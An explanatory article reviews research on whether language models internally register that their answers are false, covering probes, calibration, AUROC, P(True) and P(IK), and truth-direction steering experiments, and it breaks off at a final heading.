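# Do language models know when what they say is false?

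## What it means for a model to know that an answer is false

Large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present a false or unsupported statement as fact. Researchers call this hallucination. Experiments since the early 2020s suggest that a model can carry a signal that an answer is false or doubtful and still state it as fact. Some of these experiments test how well models estimate their own chances of being right, and others examine the numbers a model computes before it answers. The results suggest that a model lacking a fact and filling the gap with something plausible may not explain every hallucination. Researchers disagree about what the signal is.

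In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, and it never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had also trained a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. The classifier scored "BMW" at 0.024 and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, at 0.465. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur, and even here the classifier scored the right answer just under 0.5. Still, the model's internal activity held enough information to reject "BMW", the answer the model was set to give.

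### From hidden states to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. To write an answer, it selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer revises the hidden states it receives, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings on factual recall, using the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers assemble facts about Obama in the hidden states of his name. Middle layers carry this information to the last token of the prompt. Upper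 layers then extract the attribute that completes the prompt, "Honolulu".

From the final hidden state the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The decoding method selects a token only after this step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable ones. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

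For a yes-or-no question, the last step depends on a single number, the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. If the decoder must choose between those two tokens and takes the more likely one, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Information about the right answer can be present in the hidden states, the output probabilities or the words themselves, and it can be lost between one stage and the next. Gekhman and colleagues use "hidden knowledge" to mean what a researcher can read from the hidden states but not from the output probabilities.

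The tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier and usually a linear one. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(correct) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

To train a probe, researchers collect answers, label each as correct or incorrect, run them through the model and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then fit the probe's weights so that correct answers score high and incorrect ones low, leaving the language model unchanged. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reads the hidden state at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the Volvo case, Gekhman and colleagues drew on about 2,000 separate questions, kept mostly those that the model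 could answer, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. Training a probe requires access to a model's internals, so most of the experiments use open models of modest size.

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If true and false statements separate along that direction, researchers call it a truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use "truth" to mean factual accuracy, so "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" counts as false.

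The labels come from outside the model, which limits what a probe can show. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain something that correlates with correctness. This may be truth, or a property that usually accompanies truth in the training examples. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) adds that a successful probe does not show that the model uses this information when it answers.

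### Calibration and AUROC

There are two common ways to grade a score meant to indicate correctness, whether it comes from a probe or from the model's own probabilities.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to answers and how often those answers are correct. If a model is calibrated, seven in ten of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measure calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by sorting predictions into ten groups of equal size, comparing the average probability in each group with the share that were correct, and averaging the gaps.

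AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score separates correct from incorrect items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two true statements at 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a true and a false statement, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Gekhman and colleagues grade the Volvo question in much the same way. It had two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The output probabilities ordered three of these pairs correctly, and their probe ordered all eight correctly.

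A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. Conversely, if two true statements score 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.6, the AUROC is a perfect 1, yet anyone who accepts every statement above 0.5 will accept all four. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the cut-off between "true" and "false" falls.

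AUROC also depends on which answers are paired. If the correct answers come mostly from easy questions and the incorrect ones from hard questions, a score that measures only difficulty will have a high AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that question difficulty is the same for both.

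### Three kinds of knowing

"The model knew" can mean that it held the right answer, that it could recognise the stated answer as false, or that it could recognise that it did not know. Both people and models can have some of these abilities without the others.

One possible meaning is that the model holds the right answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, credit a model with an answer if it produces that answer in all of six attempts at a neutral prompt. By this test, Gemma 2 9B holds "pentahedron" as the name for a solid with five flat faces. Yet it answered "pentagon" when the researchers asked the same question with an instruction to be entirely factual and precise. This is an error despite knowledge, whereas an error from ignorance is a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the model never produces in those attempts.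 The test does not establish whether the model would have rejected "pentagon" if asked. The Volvo case provides some discouraging evidence on that point. When asked to judge the candidates, Gemma gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same probability of being correct, 0.980, although the probe ranked every correct candidate above every incorrect one. If the probe's ranking counts as holding the answer, the model held it without being able to recognise a wrong answer as false.

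Recognising that an answer is false does not require knowing the right one. A person can be sure that Vienna is not the capital of Australia without knowing what the capital is. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but the model said no and offered the factorisation 13 × 745. In a separate session, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. That denial is enough to reject the factorisation but not to establish that 9677 is prime, since it could have other factors.

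A model can recognise that it does not know something before it has an answer to judge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports directions in the hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises the athlete or film that a question is about. This signal can indicate that an answer would be a guess, but it contains no answer and so cannot identify a false one. A model with such a signal may still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had no settled answer, but none of its replies expressed any uncertainty.

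Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes to be true, with the confidence one has, so a sincere mistake is honest but untruthful. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness, but only the narrow sense leaves open whether a false answer is dishonest.

### Three readings of the evidence

On one reading, a model can know that its answer is false. Orgad and colleagues hold that a model may encode the correct answer internally and still repeatedly generate a wrong one, perhaps because mechanisms that favour likely text override those that favour truth. Marks and Tegmark likewise distinguish falsehoods that come from not knowing better from statements that the model apparently knows to be false. Cheang and colleagues argue instead that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations,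 whether or not the result is true. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" has nothing stored about her, and its hidden states reflect this. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago is using the same strong association that lets it say, correctly, that he studied there, so the hidden states look alike in both cases. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues concede that a model trained to predict whether it knows an answer could be learning how hard the question is in general. On a third reading, the model distinguishes true from false almost up to the point of answering. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that in the yes-or-no tasks they studied, the verdict usually reaches the output logits, but the decision threshold then erases it. If valid conclusions get logit margins around 5 and invalid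 ones around 2, the model has distinguished them but will still answer YES to all of them, because both margins are above zero.

The remedy depends on which of these readings is right. If models know an answer is false and give it anyway, developers can use a probe to flag doubtful answers or to choose among several, or they can intervene on the hidden states directly. If the signal tracks recall, the same probe will flag the invented birthplace of Brenda Johnston but miss the false one for Obama, and the correction has to come from another source, such as a search engine. If the threshold is at fault, adjusting that one number may be enough, with no need to look inside the model. Villuri and colleagues use this adjustment as a test. It should repair the answers if the output logits already separate right from wrong, and fail if only a probe can separate them.

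The choice also affects what kind of fault hallucination is. A model that encodes "false" and outputs "true" could be dishonest. If its hidden states register only that it is recalling something, its mistake about Obama is a failure of competence. Yona and colleagues call this kind of confident error an honest mistake. A badly placed threshold is harder to classify, because the model has the information but the rule that turns it into an answer is skewed. Honesty can also be in question when the model does not have the right answer. Kalai and colleagues, who want benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know", compare models to students who bluff in an exam, where a guess may earn a point and a blank earns nothing. Students who bluff are aware that they are guessing, even though they do not know the answer.

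## Models can often estimate whether their own answers are right

The argument that models know more than they state began with research on calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested four language models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They were pretrained models, also called base models, which had learned only to predict the next token of existing text, not to act as assistants.

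The researchers began with multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled each option with a letter and the model answered with a letter, so the probability it assigned to each letter served as its confidence in that option. In this format the largest model was well calibrated on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

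The result depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out an option in full. The researchers would not expect the model to be calibrated at all if it could not see the options first, because the probability of one answer would then be split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. This weakness is notable because choosing "none of the above" means rejecting every other option, which is closer to recognising a falsehood than ranking the options against each other is.

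### P(True): grading an answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested that ability directly by having the models grade their own answers. They sampled an answer from a model, then gave the same model a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the next token is P(True), its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The procedure needs no additional training.

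The test covered trivia questions (TriviaQA), missing words in stories (Lambada), arithmetic, school-level maths problems (GSM8k) and short Python programs (HumanEval). When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was much more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Adding twenty examples made the calibration reasonable but improved the AUROC less. Apparently the models could already rank their answers by how likely they were to be correct, and the examples mostly taught them which probabilities to assign.

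The models also did better on short-answer tasks when the prompt showed five of their own attempts at the question before asking whether one of them was correct. Some of this gain may come from detecting which answer recurs rather than judging whether it is true. Models of every size graded answers from smaller models more accurately than their own. This is to be expected, since a model's own wrong answers are ones it already treated as plausible.

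### P(IK): predicting success before answering

Models estimate P(True) for a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for this estimate and fine-tuned the whole model on these labels. Unlike training a probe, this fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a good P(IK) score shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that it was already doing so.

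On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows its AUROC on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python together.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words (Lambada) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
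| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths problems (GSM8k), never in training | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to Lambada, where it gave low scores to nearly everything. On GSM8k, broader training made the model better at ranking questions by whether it could answer them, but it went from underconfident to overconfident. A developer could not assume that a P(IK) of 70% meant a 70% chance of a correct answer on a new kind of task.

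P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, even though the model had been trained only on questions without added material. Hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), even when they were incorrect, but correct hints raised it more.

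P(IK) could still be measuring only how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data, on the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. If P(IK) tracked only general difficulty, both models should give higher scores to the same set. Instead, each model gave higher average scores to the set it had answered correctly. A averaged 0.463 on its own set and 0.408 on B's, while B averaged 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's.

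These gaps are small, and a second test weakens the case further. The researchers trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. B had an advantage only in predicting its own successes, at 0.872 against A's 0.846. Most of what P(IK) captures therefore seems to be something another model can learn roughly as well, and question difficulty is the obvious candidate. Later researchers have made similar comparisons with probes.

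### What preference training does to calibration

People rarely use base models directly. Developers turn them into assistants partly through preference training, which makes a model more likely to give responses that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates responses and training reinforces those that earn a high reward.

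Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI (2023) found in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and much less calibrated after post-training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports the same pattern in Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models were poorly calibrated, but that dividing every logit by a temperature *T* before converting the logits to probabilities largely fixed the problem. If one option leads its only rival by 5 logits, it has a probability of 0.993 at *T* = 1 and 0.881 at *T* = 2.5, the value they used. The same temperature worked for three different tests. With two options, the correction lowers extreme confidence without changing the ranking of answers by confidence. Its success suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the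 models' confidence without destroying the information behind it.

Adjusting the temperature does not always fully correct a model's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) examines a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Temperature adjustment reduced the model's calibration error only from 0.195 to 0.113, while fine-tuning designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024. Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that several closed models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers than when researchers used their token probabilities, although the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

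Some of the damage to calibration comes from rewarding correct answers. Suppose a model's evidence favours answer X with a probability of 60% and answer Y with 40%. If it samples them in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always answers X, it will be right 60% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the model's probability of answering X towards 1, so that probability no longer reflects how strong the evidence is. Scoring rules that reward guessing also push models to commit to an answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of reinforcement learning that rewards whole responses for being correct.

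The choice of training algorithm also affects calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict random outcomes whose true probabilities the researchers knew. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, pushed the predictions to the extremes and produced a calibration error of 0.24. Two other algorithms, and GRPO without one of its normalisation steps, kept the error below 0.01. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave models well calibrated, at least when the task is to predict a probability.

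More recent models still rank their answers well but are poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured confidence in five open models, using answer probabilities for classification tasks and a version of P(True) for open-ended ones. Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, but average calibration error was between 0.11 and 0.26 because confidence scores clustered near 0 and 1. In one application, Qwen3 4B looked up a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%.

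Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. This suggests that developers can repair calibration. Xie and colleagues attribute the original miscalibration to reinforcement learning, but their experiment is weak evidence for that. Qwen had already been through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and another round left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809 and slightly reduced the calibration error, to 0.135.

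### Calibration over meanings

The probability of a token is a poor measure of confidence in an open-ended answer, because the same answer can start with different tokens, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris." *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, confidence is 70%.

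The Apple researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated by this measure. Model size made little difference, unlike in the 2022 experiments. Many assistant versions were overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version with DPO was not.

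Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated because training to predict text leaves few easy improvements unused. If a base model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of its top answer would reduce its prediction error, so training should already have made that change. However, the change is possible only if the model can, in effect, predict from the question how its own answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements. They support the other steps with partial proofs and experiments.

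The theory does not predict calibration when a model has to do a long calculation, because the model usually cannot tell what answer it will reach before doing it. In an experiment that supports the theory, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. On the school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it less often than that accuracy warranted.

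This is some of the best evidence that pretraining gives models information about their own uncertainty without anyone training them to report it. It also shows how a calibrated model can hallucinate. If 40% of a model's sampled answers are Paris and the rest are different cities, its uncertainty is visible only across the whole set, because each answer may be stated with no sign of doubt.

### Current models

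Developers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, so researchers in recent studies mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number. How closely that number matches accuracy varies greatly by task, even for one model. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, its stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time.

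The largest gap between a model's estimates and its results comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the Ultra version of the model choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its actual success rate was 10.3%. The design probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates tend to be ones where the model overestimated its chances. Even so, a calibrated model would have settled at least half of the conjectures it chose.

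In the portrait study, most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, and their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The July models did better on both measures, which suggests progress. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged the age of authors. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. This is one narrow task, but it shows that a model can have a consistent level of confidence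 that doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right.

Whether a model declines to answer is a separate question from how well it judges the answers it gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the models' training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. The models' combined scores for restraint and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all of them could extract information from a document when it was there. Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, though 14 models are too few to be sure.

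*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The improvement is large, especially since the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

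Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so when it lacked the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Artificial Analysis calls the wrong answers' share of all the questions a model fails to get right its hallucination rate. Versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A low rate shows that a model often holds back when it would otherwise be wrong, which it can do while knowing very little.

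### From grading to asserting

A model that states an answer and then gives it a low P(True) provides the simplest argument that models know more than they say. The model isn't trained between the two steps, so whatever lets it reject the answer was already stored in it when it gave the answer, or followed from what was stored.

A model can recognise some of its own errors and still miss most of them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma marked 98% of the right answers as correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones, so it recognised about a third of its errors. When the researchers then asked for a second answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

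One reply is that asking the model afterwards whether its answer is right starts a new computation. The model first has to produce a name from the question alone, whereas grading is the different task of checking whether a complete answer fits the question. On this view, the model did not suppress a doubt when it answered, because it had not yet formed one. P(IK) partly avoids this objection because the model estimates it before answering, but the training this required may have created the ability being measured.

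Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested when Gemma evaluates its answers. They focused on the line break immediately after the answer. A language model's hidden state at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so at the line break Gemma has no information that a request for a confidence rating will follow. The researchers took the hidden state at that point from a question on which Gemma was unsure and inserted it into a case in which Gemma was confident. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. When they blocked the position that produces the rating from reading the question and answer directly, the ratings changed no more than in a control test.

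Gemma thus evaluates its answer without being asked. But the same interventions did not change its stated confidence when applied at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word. The evaluation that drives the rating seems to form as the answer ends, too late to influence that choice. The experiments suggest that by the end of the answer Gemma often has information that could support a warning or a correction in the next sentence, but they do not show it choosing an answer it had already judged to be wrong.

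## Truth and falsehood are separable in the hidden states

Other researchers have used probes to look for an evaluation like Gemma's, starting with the simpler case of single, prewritten sentences that are plainly true or false. If one truth direction worked on every topic, a developer could use it to find out what a model takes to be true without asking it.

### Statements the model only reads

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs some information about truth to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a remark that this is an old misconception becomes more likely.

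Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a true value from a table and made a false version by swapping in a value from another row, which turned "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden states at five of the 32 layers. They then trained a small neural network to label each sentence true or false from its hidden states. To test the network on one topic, they trained it only on the other five, so it could not succeed by memorising which cities are in which countries.

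The classifier's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50%. With Llama 2, it ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training text contained less about the elements. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences did not reveal whether they were true. Asking OPT directly, with three or five labeled examples in the prompt, also gave about 54%. That comparison favors the classifier, which learned from thousands of labeled examples.

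These results don't show whether a classifier can detect a model's own falsehoods, because OPT was reading sentences that the researchers had written. A model that registers "34" as the wrong atomic number for hydrogen may never make that mistake itself. Azaria and Mitchell therefore ran a smaller test in which OPT read a true statement and wrote the next sentence. This produced 245 factual sentences, about half of them true. The classifier, still trained on the supplied statements, labeled between 56% and 64% of the sentences correctly, depending on the layer, and labeled about 70% of the sentences as true. Using some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off for the classifier raised its accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%.

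The signal was therefore weaker on the kind of sentence that matters for hallucination. Some of the drop may come from ambiguous sentences. The human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, for instance, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. A model's own falsehoods may also be harder to detect because the model gave them a high enough probability to generate them.

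Azaria and Mitchell also explain how a model could write a sentence that its hidden states then mark as false. The model commits to one token at a time, so it can start a sentence that has few true endings. "Pluto is the smallest" is a reasonable start because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. On this account, the evidence of error appears after the model has written the word that caused it, which fits the timing of the evaluation in Gemma.

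### Separating truth from plausibility

A classifier trained on such sentences may pick up something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark tried to build cleaner tests, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Each of their main datasets follows a single template. One has statements about which country a city is in, another has translations of Spanish words, and two compare numbers, one with "larger than" and the other with "smaller than". Other datasets negate the city and Spanish statements or join two city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" dataset, each half was true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement was true half the time. The researchers also tested their probes on messier statements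 from earlier work.

A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect plausibility, since true sentences are usually also likely ones. Negated statements help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model ranks France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability that the model assigned to the text was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that measured only plausibility would therefore tend to get the negated statements backwards. For comparison, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

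To find which hidden states to study, researchers had a model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run where Toronto replaced Chicago. Replacing the states at the end of the sentence, including the full stop, moved the model's label towards TRUE. Those positions appear to hold a summary of the whole statement, so the later experiments read the hidden states there.

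Marks and Tegmark first plotted these hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the two larger models, true and false statements from the main datasets formed visibly separate groups along the first two of these. The method doesn't use the true/false labels, so the separation can't come from fitting to them. The datasets make this separation easier to find, because statements built on one template differ in few ways other than truth.

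The larger the model, the more similar the directions in which different datasets separated into true and false. In the smallest model, number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the largest model, they separated in the same direction. A similar shift occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

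Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers may represent a feature such as "close association", which links Paris to France. This feature correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Later layers may then compute a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both. Critics who think that probes detect recall emphasize features like close association.

The transfer results support the more abstract reading. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, which have almost nothing in common with number comparisons. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text also did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. But they did worse than chance on datasets where the two conflict.

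### The difference-of-means probe

Marks and Tegmark also proposed a simpler way to find a truth direction, which they call mass-mean probing. It needs no fitting procedure. If *μ*⁺ is the average hidden state of the true statements and *μ*⁻ the average of the false ones, the direction is

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the probe scores a new hidden state *h* by its position relative to *m*, the midpoint between the two averages:

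p(true) = σ(*θ* · (*h* − *m*))

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements have the states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two false ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so the direction is (3, −1) and the midpoint is (2.5, 1.5). A new statement has the state (4, 2), which differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of this difference with the direction is 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4. This is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true, with a score of σ(4), or about 0.98.

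The usual alternative is to fit the weights by logistic regression. If another feature overlaps with truth in the hidden states, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. That can help classification, but the tilted direction may not be the one along which the model represents truth. The difference of means avoids the tilt. When the new statements come from the same dataset as the training examples, Marks and Tegmark correct for the interference separately, by multiplying the direction by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

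In the larger models, the two methods classified statements about equally well, but their results differed when the researchers used the directions to change what the model did.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labeled statements about Spanish words, followed by a third for it to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if the statement was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe.

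They measured the effect through *D*, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE):

effect = (*D* for false statements after the change − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. If *D* were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the change raised −0.8 to 0.56, the effect would be 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. The table gives the results for three kinds of training data, along with the corresponding effect for making the model call true statements false.

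| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
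| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Moving the hidden states along a direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary, often almost completely. This is stronger evidence than accurate classification because it shows that later layers respond to changes along that direction.

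The last row shows that a large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text is a poor guide to truth, yet it still had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they note that the true Spanish statements are also the likely ones. They also acknowledge that they cannot use statements this simple to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The model was labeling statements supplied to it, so the experiment does not show whether the same kind of change makes a model's own answers more truthful.

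### The search for a universal direction

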